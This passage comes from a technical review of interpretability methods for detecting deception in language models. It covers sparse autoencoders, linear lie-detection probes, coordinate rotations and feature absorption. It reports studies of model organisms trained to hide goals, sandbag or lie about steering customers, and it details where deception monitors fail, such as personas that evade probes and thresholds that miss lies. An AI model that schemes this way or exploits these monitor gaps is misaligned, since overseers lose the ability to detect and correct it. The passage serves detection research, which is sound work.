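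Muon may achieve less in ordinary use, because developers rarely apply it to the whole model. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that they typically train embeddings and biases with Adam, and the embedding writes directly to the residual stream. It also reports that the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 was trained with a variant of Muon, so the question already matters for large models.

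*ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) describes some other new methods that run Adam in rotated coordinates. One of these, SOAP, significantly reduced outliers in experiments by He and colleagues. Changing the optimiser after pretraining seems to have little effect. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), models fine-tuned with Muon had lower kurtosis than those fine-tuned with Adam on four benchmarks, slightly higher on two and about the same on two. An optimiser whose updates do not depend on the choice of axes does not specifically push against an existing alignment with them. Knowing which optimiser was used is therefore not enough to tell whether a model has special coordinates, but anyone with its activations can measure the kurtosis before and after a random rotation.

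### Coordinate lists before and after relabelling

Researchers sometimes publish lists of the coordinates that matter most for a behaviour. Sweeney devised an audit for such lists. The auditor reorders the stream's coordinates, flips some of their signs, adjusts the weights to match, and confirms that the outputs are the same. The auditor then repeats the original analysis and compares the two lists, first as they stand and then after translating the new coordinate numbers back into the old ones.

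One test used a common attribution method, which multiplies each coordinate's value by the output's gradient with respect to it. Rotation changed the outputs of four language models by about 0.00002, which is floating-point error. The lists of the ten most important coordinates before and after rotation had no entries in common, but all ten matched after translation into the same coordinates. An analysis of refusal in Llama 2 also gave a full match after translation. These results follow from the algebra. Little overlap is expected before translation, because two random lists of ten from Llama 2's 4,096 coordinates would share only about 0.02 entries on average. The audit is useful mainly as a check on software, since it would expose a pipeline that confuses a coordinate number with a property of the model.

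The signs of the coordinates matter as much as their positions. Sweeney took a small set of additional weights that enabled Qwen2.5-1.5B to classify the sentiment of film reviews with 94.5 per cent accuracy, and moved it to a relabelled copy of the model. Accuracy was 94.4 per cent when both the order and the signs were translated, but fell to 52.3 per cent, no better than without the additional weights, when only the order was translated.

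Coordinate numbers can still be useful between a model and its descendants. Sweeney found that fine-tuned and further-trained descendants of a model kept between 96.2 and 100 per cent of their coordinates in place. Between Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, which come from separate pretraining runs, only 28 of 896 coordinates had a partner that stayed the same across different kinds of text. A monitor that reads a numbered coordinate might therefore keep working after fine-tuning, but it would almost certainly fail on the next pretrained model.

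### Sparse autoencoders rotate with the model

People sometimes infer from all this that SAE latents are arbitrary too, because the SAE reads from a stream with arbitrary axes. This is a mistake, because the SAE can rotate with the model, as Yao and colleagues showed. Recall that latent i has the value ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ). If the stream becomes Rx, replace wᵢ with Rwᵢ. Rotating two vectors together leaves their dot product unchanged:

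(Rwᵢ) · (Rx) + bᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ

Every latent therefore fires on the same inputs, with the same strength, as before. Applying R to the decoder directions dᵢ and the constant c turns the reconstruction x̂ into Rx̂. Rotation preserves the lengths of the decoder directions and of the error, since ‖Rx − Rx̂‖ = ‖x − x̂‖, so both terms of the SAE's loss are unchanged.

Linear probes and steering vectors transform in the same way. Sweeney relabelled the residual stream coordinates of TinyLlama, a small Llama-style model, and applied the same change to steering vectors for sentiment, sycophancy and refusal. The vectors' effects changed by less than 0.00003 on average, even though their ten largest coordinates were almost entirely different.

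Suppose a safety case reports that a deception latent never activated during a set of conversations. Rotating the model and its SAE together leaves the latent's activations unchanged, so the report remains true even though the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. The serious doubts about SAE evidence are that one activation can have several sparse codes and that two training runs can learn different dictionaries. Both would remain if the axes were fixed. In practice, rotation matters mainly as a source of error. If engineers rotate a model to compress it but forget to rotate the SAE, the deception latent will compute a meaningless dot product and may fail to activate for that reason.

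### Rotations between separately trained models

Two models trained from different random seeds compute slightly different functions, so they are not exact rotations of each other, but they may be close. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested this on a two-layer network with 104,000 parameters that tracks nested brackets, and on nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small language model whose residual stream has 512 coordinates. It measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation.

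An SAE trained on one model and applied unchanged to another scored below 0 at every internal layer of the bracket network and in most layers of Pythia. McCann then ran a batch of text through both models and computed the single rotation that brought their activations closest together. With that rotation, the SAE scored 0.97 to 0.99 on the bracket network and 0.85 to 0.99 on Pythia. The Pythia rotations looked random: their distance from "no rotation" was within 0.1 per cent of the value expected for a random rotation, though the match was looser on the bracket network.

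Good reconstruction is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. On the bracket network, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored 0.94 to 0.98 when reconstructed by the same SAE, so a rotation that merely aligned the directions of greatest variation could account for most of the recovery. Comparing single latents is a stricter test. On Pythia, the average correlation between a latent's firing on two models rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, which is still far from a match.

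Another result is hard to reconcile with random rotation. When McCann trained a separate SAE on each Pythia model, the decoder directions in the intermediate layers matched closely without any correction, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. If the two streams differed by a random rotation, the decoder directions should differ by the same rotation, and the best match among a few thousand latents should have a cosine below about 0.2. McCann explains the match by proposing that the decoders align while the encoders read from a rotated frame, but a decoder has to reconstruct activations in that same frame.

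Other work supports the more modest claim that training leaves the orientation of the residual stream largely undetermined. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) compared two 125-million-parameter models trained from different seeds. Their internal concepts lay in almost perpendicular frames, although the directions used to read their outputs agreed. Oskin also chose a random basis before training and got the model to adopt it with no loss of quality.

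McCann did not test models with more than 10 billion parameters, and there is already some reason for caution at 1.5 billion. Sweeney fitted a rotation between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B that explained only about 15 per cent of the variance on new text, while a general linear map explained 47 per cent. This does not refute McCann's hypothesis, because the two models are successive generations rather than two seeds of one training recipe. But a developer trying to carry a dictionary of safety-relevant latents over to a new model faces a situation closer to Sweeney's, where a rotation alone would not be enough.

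## Linear probes for deception

A developer who moves to a new model may have to train a new dictionary for it. A linear probe requires only activations from labelled cases, such as honest and deceptive answers, and no dictionary. For an activation h, the probe computes the score w · h + b, where w is the direction fitted to separate the two groups and b is a constant. It flags the answer if the score is above a threshold.

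### Which probes survive a change of coordinates

Suppose every activation h becomes h′ = Ah, where A is any invertible matrix. A can rotate the space, stretch it, or both. Whether a probe refitted to the new activations makes the same predictions depends on how researchers fit it.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability and chooses w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. Let A⁻ᵀ be the transpose of the inverse of A. In the new coordinates, the weights w′ = A⁻ᵀw give every activation its old score:

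w′ᵀh′ = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = wᵀh

Every set of scores that was possible before is still possible, so the best fit makes the same predictions.

A simpler method uses the difference of means. It sets w to μ, the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one. In the new coordinates μ becomes Aμ, and the score becomes

(Aμ)ᵀ(Ah) = μᵀAᵀAh

This equals μᵀh for every μ and h only if AᵀA = I, which means that A is orthogonal (a rotation or reflection).

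For example, suppose the honest mean is (0,0) and the deceptive mean is (1,1), with the threshold halfway between them. The probe's direction is the difference between the means, (1,1), so the activation (2, −0.5) scores 1.5 against a threshold of 1 and is flagged as deceptive. If the second coordinate is doubled, the direction becomes (1,2) and the activation becomes (2, −1). The activation now scores 0 against a threshold of 2.5, so the probe classifies it as honest. The weights of a logistic probe would instead change from (1,1) to (1, 0.5), and the score would still be 1.5.

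Logistic probes are less stable in practice than this algebra suggests. Researchers usually add a penalty on the length of w, and only an orthogonal A preserves that length in general. Without a penalty, there is no best fit if some direction separates the training examples perfectly, because lengthening w along that direction always improves the fit. The direction w approaches then depends on the training procedure. Many researchers also rescale each coordinate to unit variance first, as Yoo and Skapars (2026) do in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. This cancels any stretching along the axes, but the rescaling depends on the choice of axes, so with a penalty even a rotation can change the probe.

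Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. If two representations count as the same whenever an invertible linear map turns one into the other, we can still meaningfully say that a linear probe can separate honest from deceptive answers, but not that the deception direction is perpendicular to the refusal direction. Stretching the space is one such map, and it can change the angle between the two directions.

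### Choosing an inner product

An inner product is a rule for computing lengths and angles, and the usual choice is the dot product. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show that training gives no reason to prefer it at the model's output. The model scores each candidate word y by λ · γ(y), where λ is the final activation and γ(y) is the word's output vector. Multiplying every γ(y) by A and every λ by A⁻ᵀ leaves all the scores, and therefore the training loss, unchanged, but it can completely change the angles between concept directions.

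Their proposal is to choose an inner product that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Park and colleagues assume that learning that a random word from the vocabulary is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads them to the rule

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

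where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary. When A changes the vectors, it also changes the covariance matrix to A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and the two changes cancel. The assumption still leaves one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 while acknowledging that they have no principle for doing so.

The same fix works for the difference-of-means probe. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the score μᵀΣ⁻¹h stays the same under every invertible A. This is essentially linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method.

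Park and colleagues tested their inner product on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. Most pairs were nearly perpendicular, and many of the exceptions involved related concepts, such as verb forms or pairs of languages. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. Some of it is expected by chance, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. The inner product also applies only to the model's final representations, and Park and colleagues leave open how to extend it to the intermediate layers that deception probes usually read.

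### Why different directions can classify equally well

Fixing the coordinates and the inner product still does not determine the probe's direction. Suppose researchers have 1,000 training examples with 4,096-dimensional activations. A subspace of at least 3,096 dimensions is then perpendicular to every training activation. If a probe direction w has length 1 and lies in the span of the training activations, adding a vector v of length 10 from that subspace leaves every training score unchanged, but the cosine between w and w + v is only 1/√101, or about 0.1. The two probes give different scores only on new activations with a component along v. A penalty on length would select w, but which vector is shorter depends on the coordinates.

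More data does not always show which difference a probe detects, because deceptive answers can differ from honest ones in several ways at once. They may be more evasive, follow an instruction to lie, or contradict something the model represents as true. If each difference has its own direction, a probe along any of them could separate the training examples. Park and colleagues describe the same problem with a probe for French, which could partly detect gender if the French texts were disproportionately about men. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that models represent different forms of deception differently, or along many linear directions at once.

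### A deception probe and its replication

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* (2025), a study of Llama 3.3 70B by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AISI rebuilt the probe for *Did you lie?* and describe the method. The training data pair factual statements with system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, that call for either honesty or deception. The contrast between prompts keeps the probe from relying on the wording of the answer, though it could still learn to detect traces of the instruction. The researchers cut the last five words of each statement and train the probe on activations from the last five remaining tokens. An answer's score is the average of the probe's scores on its tokens. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe flags 1 per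 cent of ordinary answers to a set of everyday requests.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a response by its average token score. With the threshold set using average scores, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of deceptive responses.

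Cooney and colleagues then tested the method on lies that a model had learned in training. They fine-tuned two Qwen models to make 13 "model organisms", models with a deliberately installed flaw. One believed that the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately did badly at maths and denied it. They kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed that it believed the opposite. The probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed, and chance is 0.5.

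Part of this failure came from the threshold. AUROC depends only on ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, so its scores still held some information about who was lying, but most of it was lost at the old threshold. The probe was also near chance when a system prompt, rather than training, told the model to hide the user's gender, so fine-tuning was not the only cause. A second probe, trained on activations from when the model answers "did you lie?", did well on the prompted version (0.85) but reached only 0.65 on trained lies.

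### Transfer to new kinds of deception

A probe can fail on new data because the model does not represent the distinction there, or because the probe learned the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars separated these explanations using Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets, two about a model hiding insider trading and one about sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The probe's AUROCs were 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. Probes trained directly on the new datasets reached 0.87 to 0.95, so the distinction was linearly readable there.

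Yoo and Skapars then looked for a better direction within the original training data. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Using labelled examples from each new dataset, they selected the components that transferred best, but still fitted the probe's weights on the role-playing data alone. With only 8 to 15 components, AUROC rose to about 0.93 on the harder insider-trading test and 0.83 on sandbagging. The components the original probe relied on most transferred no better than the full activations. This is direct evidence that one training set can support several directions, and that the one a standard probe finds may work poorly on other datasets.

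A developer facing an unknown kind of deception has no labelled examples for making that selection. Yoo and Skapars had a language model read descriptions of the components and pick those likely to generalise. This raised the result to 0.881 on insider trading but only to 0.662 on sandbagging. The experiment used one small model and one source of training data.

The detectors often learn something superficial instead. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned whole models to classify their own lies, a more flexible method than a linear probe. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data but stayed at 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. Similarity of form predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories of lie did. For example, a detector trained on models denying that they could draw with text characters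 worked on models feigning weakness at chess, but one trained on factual lies did not work on role-play.

When training and test examples share a format, a probe can also seem to transfer better than it does. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers in science and history. But all the lies followed one template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues report a more extreme case, involving a detector that used text embeddings rather than the model's own activations. It caught 89 per cent of sandbagging when the honest and deceptive examples came from different models, but only 2 per cent when they came from the same model, because it had learned to recognise which model wrote the text.

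The strongest evidence for probes comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts in 28 families. They defined their target as a statement that the model believes to be false, so they did not have to infer intent. In most training examples, something earlier in the conversation contradicts the statement, so the label does not depend on which model is being studied. After a suspect answer, they appended a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

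They tested these probes on eight Qwen models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that concealed a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that sandbagged on maths. The training data contained no examples of these hidden goals, so the probes did transfer to new ones. These results are also much better than the 0.75 that Cooney and colleagues found with their probes. But the probe used here was a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens, so the results do not show that a single direction would be enough. Comparing the probabilities the model gave to a confession and a denial worked about as well, with a median of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

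In a separate test, Hollinsworth and colleagues monitored AI agents that had been told to carry out a hidden side task. Simple linear probes scored within 0.05 of more complex probes on most of the larger models, although on one, Kimi K3, they scored 0.89 against 0.98. Performance was still rising with more data when the full training set was used. Hopkins and colleagues, however, found that more varied training data did not help. They used about 5,000 examples per training run, so the difference in scale may explain the disagreement, but the two projects also used different kinds of detector.

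The eighth model organism shows a limit that more data may not remove. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94 per cent of the false denials, at a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, when the system prompt identified the user as a business customer. It caught only 2 per cent when the prompt identified the user as a free customer, although the model gave the same denial. They suggest that the model adopts a different persona for free users, one that in a sense does not believe it has the goal. On that reading the probe is working correctly, but an auditor who tested the model only with free customers would learn nothing about the hidden goal. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that probes would transfer better if they targeted such personas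 rather than being trained directly on raw activations.

A high AUROC can also hide poor performance at the low false-alarm rates that monitoring requires. For *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) recorded agents handling everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and labelled reports that contradicted what the agent had done. Their probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8 per cent of false claims at a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, and 18.9 per cent at 1 per cent. They replayed the transcripts through a separate open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations. The probe could therefore detect only what a reader might infer from the transcript, not the internal state of the agent that made the claim.

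### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

A probe can also take SAE latents as its input. This might improve transfer, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental differences in the data. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the idea on harmful intent, meaning requests for the model to do something harmful.

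The experiment used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 training examples, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 from different datasets. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, text designed to get past a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts contained alarming text but asked only for a word count or a list of synonyms. The test on new data used jailbreaks and rewordings that were not in the training set.

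An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the new data. The best single SAE latent could not fit the training set. Combinations of about 20 latents fitted it and did well on similar data, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data, where the researchers had expected them to do better. Training the SAEs further on chat transcripts closed only about half the gap.

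To test whether the SAE had lost relevant information, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on its reconstructed activations. This probe performed worse than one trained on the original activations, by 0.002 on similar data and 0.048 on new data. Some of the missing signal was therefore in the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct. They could not tell whether the rest of the gap arose because the SAE had learned the relevant concepts badly or because harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts.

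The near-perfect result for harmful intent does not carry over to deception. The text of a request, which the model has just processed, is usually enough to judge whether the request is harmful, but whether an answer is a lie also depends on what the model believes.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that such comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. In a probing experiment the researcher names the concept in advance and supplies labels for it. An SAE is at a disadvantage there because its reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activation. They argue that SAEs are good at listing concepts that nobody specified, such as the properties of a headline that predict how many people click on it.

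In the DeepMind project, for example, one latent that separated harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team cleaned the data, which also helped the ordinary probe. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simple methods without SAEs could discover such spurious correlations about as well. Peng and colleagues explain persuasively why SAEs underperform at detecting known concepts, but it is less clear how often SAEs are the best way to discover unknown ones.

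### What a silent probe establishes

A negative result from a deception probe means that the probe did not detect the distinction it was trained on, in the activations it read and at the chosen threshold. This is a narrower result than "no deception feature fired", but it does not depend on having a complete dictionary of features. Researchers can also measure the probe's sensitivity on any kind of deception for which they have examples.

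A probe's measured sensitivity applies only to lies similar to those it was tested on. The direction that separates one kind of lie from honest statements may be nearly perpendicular to the direction for another kind. In that case, a probe trained on the first kind can give a very low score to a lie that a probe trained on the second would detect.

The hardest requirement is to obtain examples of what worries researchers most, a highly capable model that strategically lies about its goals. Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers have none. They can build substitutes, but they must first show that a substitute believes the opposite of what it says, which is already a form of lie detection. The available tests therefore over-represent lies that at least one method can detect. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors may help as one tool in a wider audit, but cannot support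 a claim such as "there is at least a 95 per cent probability that this model does not believe it has goal G".

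## Dictionary size, feature splitting and absorption

Sparse autoencoders, unlike linear probes, need no labelled examples of deception. But researchers have to choose how many latents the dictionary contains and how many can fire at once, and both choices affect which features the model seems to have.

### One latent becomes several

In 2023, researchers trained dictionaries of several sizes on a one-layer transformer. The smallest had 512 latents, including one for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data mostly as letters and digits. A dictionary with 4,096 latents had three for base64. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that one fired on letters in base64 text, another on digits, and the third on strings that encoded readable characters. This is an early example of feature splitting. Someone who saw only the larger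 dictionary and took the latent for letters to be "the base64 latent" would miss a good deal of base64 text.

A year later, Templeton and colleagues saw splitting on a much larger scale in Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million directions on the same layer. The smallest had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents about earthquakes with no apparent counterpart in the smallest, so a larger dictionary can add new concepts as well as split existing ones.

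Splitting need not be a problem if people can find all the pieces. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of one latent for words that begin with a capital L and another for those that begin with a lowercase l, which can be used together in place of a single latent. But a safety team may not know how many pieces to look for. If "deception" has split into latents for fraud, bluffing at cards and unreliable narrators, a monitor that reads only one of them will miss the other kinds.

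### How common a concept has to be

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. To see what determined whether a concept had its own latent, they took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each concept's name occurred in text similar to the training data.

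A concept's chance of having a latent rose with its frequency, reaching 50 per cent slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of live latents, meaning those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 65 per cent of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead. That left about 12 million live ones, so the threshold was roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

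This rule suggests that a latent for a concept like "an AI hiding its goals from its developers" will be hard to find, because the concept is presumably much rarer in ordinary text than potatoes or Paris. The rule may not apply directly, since it was tested on concepts that a single unambiguous word can express. It was also unclear whether the relevant frequency was that in the model's training data or in the SAE's, because the two were so similar. A refusal latent appears when SAEs are trained on chat transcripts, which suggests that the SAE's data matter. If so, researchers can lower the threshold by adding relevant text.

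A dictionary can also represent a concept without having a latent dedicated to it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Someone searching for a New York City latent would find none, even though the dictionary represented the city accurately.

### New latents and reworded ones

Leask and colleagues developed a way to tell whether a latent in a larger dictionary captures information that a smaller dictionary missed or information it already captured. They trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents each, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, and used two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

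Their method, called stitching, adds the contribution of a latent from a large SAE to the reconstruction of a small one. Suppose an activation contains a feature p at strength 1. If the small SAE doesn't reconstruct p, adding a latent that supplies p reduces the squared error from 1 to 0. If the small SAE already reconstructs p, the same addition produces 2p and raises the error from 0 to 1. Latents that lower the error are novel, while those that raise it overlap with latents already in the small SAE and can only be swapped in for them.

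Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues used the angle between directions as a shortcut. They classed a latent as novel if its cosine similarity with every direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, or 0.4 for Gemma. They chose these thresholds based on where the effect on the error tended to change sign.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. Adding these to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10 per cent. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smallest SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. When that latent was active, the smallest SAE's error was 0.589 higher than on other text, while the larger SAE's was only 0.293 higher. The smallest SAE was therefore missing information as well as describing things more coarsely.

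Some of the remaining latents did not fit the usual picture of splitting. They resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, as if the larger SAE had combined concepts. The sparsity penalty could explain this. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can represent them all, but two latents have to fire for a blue square. A dictionary with nine can give each combination its own latent, so that only one fires and the penalty is lower, but it then has no latent for blue.

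Leask and colleagues looked for such compounds by training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the GPT-2 SAEs. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The latent for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany", "famous person", astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

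As a check, they gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the original latent from five candidates. It was right 73 per cent of the time on a sample of 1,000, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2. When they replaced each part with its closest match from such an SAE, the meta-SAE reconstructed the dictionary only slightly less well.

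This is good evidence that people can make sense of the parts, but weaker evidence that the parts are more basic than the whole. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may contain something specific to Einstein that the parts leave out. The meta-SAE also has its own size and sparsity settings, and changing them could produce different parts.

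Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made up of units that cannot be broken down further. They conclude that no single dictionary size is likely to provide such a set, and advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task. They leave open whether canonical units exist, and they did not study dictionaries as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Absorption

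A latent can also have the right label and still fail to fire. Let p be the direction for deception and c the direction for code, perpendicular and each of length 1. When the model reads a deceptive comment in a program, its activation is p + c. Latents for deception and code can reconstruct this exactly by each firing at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2. A latent along (p + c)/√2 can do the same alone by firing at strength √2:

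√2 · (p + c)/√2 = p + c

The penalty is then √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good, so training favours the combined latent whenever the dictionary has room for it. The encoder only needs three simple rules:

- "deception" = ReLU((p − c) · x)
- "code" = ReLU((c − p) · x)
- "deceptive code" = ReLU(√2(p + c) · x − √2)

| Activation x | "deception" | "code" | "deceptive code" |
|---|---|---|---|
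| p | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| p + c | 0 | 0 | √2 |

Every text that activates the first latent involves deception, so anyone who inspects those texts will label it "deception". But the latent does not activate on deception in code. The dictionary represents that deception with a different latent, under another label, which someone would have to find among possibly millions of latents.

Chanin and colleagues named this problem feature absorption and proved that sparsity training encourages it when one feature always accompanies another. Their example is the word "short", which always starts with S. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short". They consider a family of SAEs in which the first latent reads f₁ − δf₂ and the second writes f₂ + δf₁, with δ between 0 and 1. Every member of the family reconstructs perfectly, and the expected penalty is

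P(both features) · (2 − δ) + P(f₁ alone)

The penalty is lowest at δ = 1, where the "starts with S" latent never fires on "short". In this proof, the penalty for representing both features falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises from 0 to 1, because it does not depend on the length of each latent's direction. The penalty that Templeton and colleagues used gives (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which also falls steadily, but from 2 to √2.

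To test whether absorption happens in real models, Chanin and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B name the first letter of words. They chose this task because the correct answer is known for every word. In one public SAE, latent 6510 looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected; a perfect score is 1). But it did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe detected the S.

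A latent for the word "short" fired instead of the main "starts with S" latent. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Switching it off affected the model's answer far more than switching off any other latent. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the latent that lay along the probe's direction before switching it off. The model was therefore getting the first letter from a latent that would naturally be labelled "short".

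They measured how often this happened using the absorption rate, which is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. A word counts as absorbed if the main latents for its letter are all inactive and one other latent, at least slightly aligned with the probe, has a clearly larger effect on the answer than any other latent.

Absorption rates were higher in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. They varied widely between letters and showed no obvious pattern across layers. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some TopK SAEs. The true rates are probably higher than those measured, since the measure excludes cases where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed feature. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, because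 by then the model has moved the letter information to a different position in the text.

There is no reason to expect deception to have the same absorption rate as spelling. Measuring the rate for deception would require a detector known to be right when the latent does not activate, and anyone with such a detector could use it instead of the latent. In the spelling task, too, the linear probe outperformed every SAE latent.

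### Too few active latents

The other choice is L0, the number of latents that fire on an average token. Researchers have usually treated it as a trade-off, in which a lower L0 gives simpler descriptions and a higher one gives more accurate reconstructions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value and that setting it too low corrupts the dictionary.

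A small calculation shows why. Suppose features a and b have strength 1 when present, and the limit is so tight that b's latent cannot fire when a's does. The SAE's constant vector adds b at some fixed strength m to every reconstruction. Let q be the fraction of a's occurrences in which b is also present. If a's latent writes a + tb instead of a, the average squared error along b is lowest at

t = q − m

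If b accompanies a half the time and m is 0.2, the best direction is a + 0.3b. If b never accompanies a, the best direction is a − 0.2b. A feature's latent therefore includes a positive component of features that often occur with it and a negative component of those that rarely do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

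They tested this on artificial activations, where the true features are known. In one test, two of five features were active on average, and one feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. Another SAE, with an L0 of 1.8, started with the correct features, but training mixed that one feature into the latents for the other four. When they made the correlations negative, the mixing became negative too.

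A larger test had 50 features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Researchers who compared the two by reconstruction quality would have rejected the correct one. An L0 of 5 affected every latent, while an L0 of 18, which was too high, spoiled some but left many intact. Starting with a low L0 and raising it during training did not fully repair the damage.

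The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs that L0 was wrong. They measured the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions, which should rise when latents contain pieces of the same features. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Across more than 100 tasks, small groups of latents were also best at detecting labelled concepts when L0 was near that value. Many public SAEs, even for large models, have an L0 below 100. On one layer of Gemma, the cosine measure was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so it is better at ruling out values that are much too low than at finding an exact optimum.

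A single L0 may not suit every concept. At an L0 of 750, some of Gemma's latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely. In the spelling experiments, Chanin and colleagues found that latents for first letters worked best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, well below 200, and that rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest values. They also found that a low L0 produced latents that were usually right when they fired but missed many cases, while a high L0 did the opposite. Missed cases matter more when a claim relies on a latent not firing, so an SAE whose latents look precise can be a poor choice for such claims.

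### Nested dictionaries

One proposed remedy for absorption is to train dictionaries inside one another. In a Matryoshka SAE, a design from 2025 named after Russian nesting dolls, the first group of latents has to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, and so does each larger group that contains it. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the reconstruction loss becomes a sum over the chosen group sizes:

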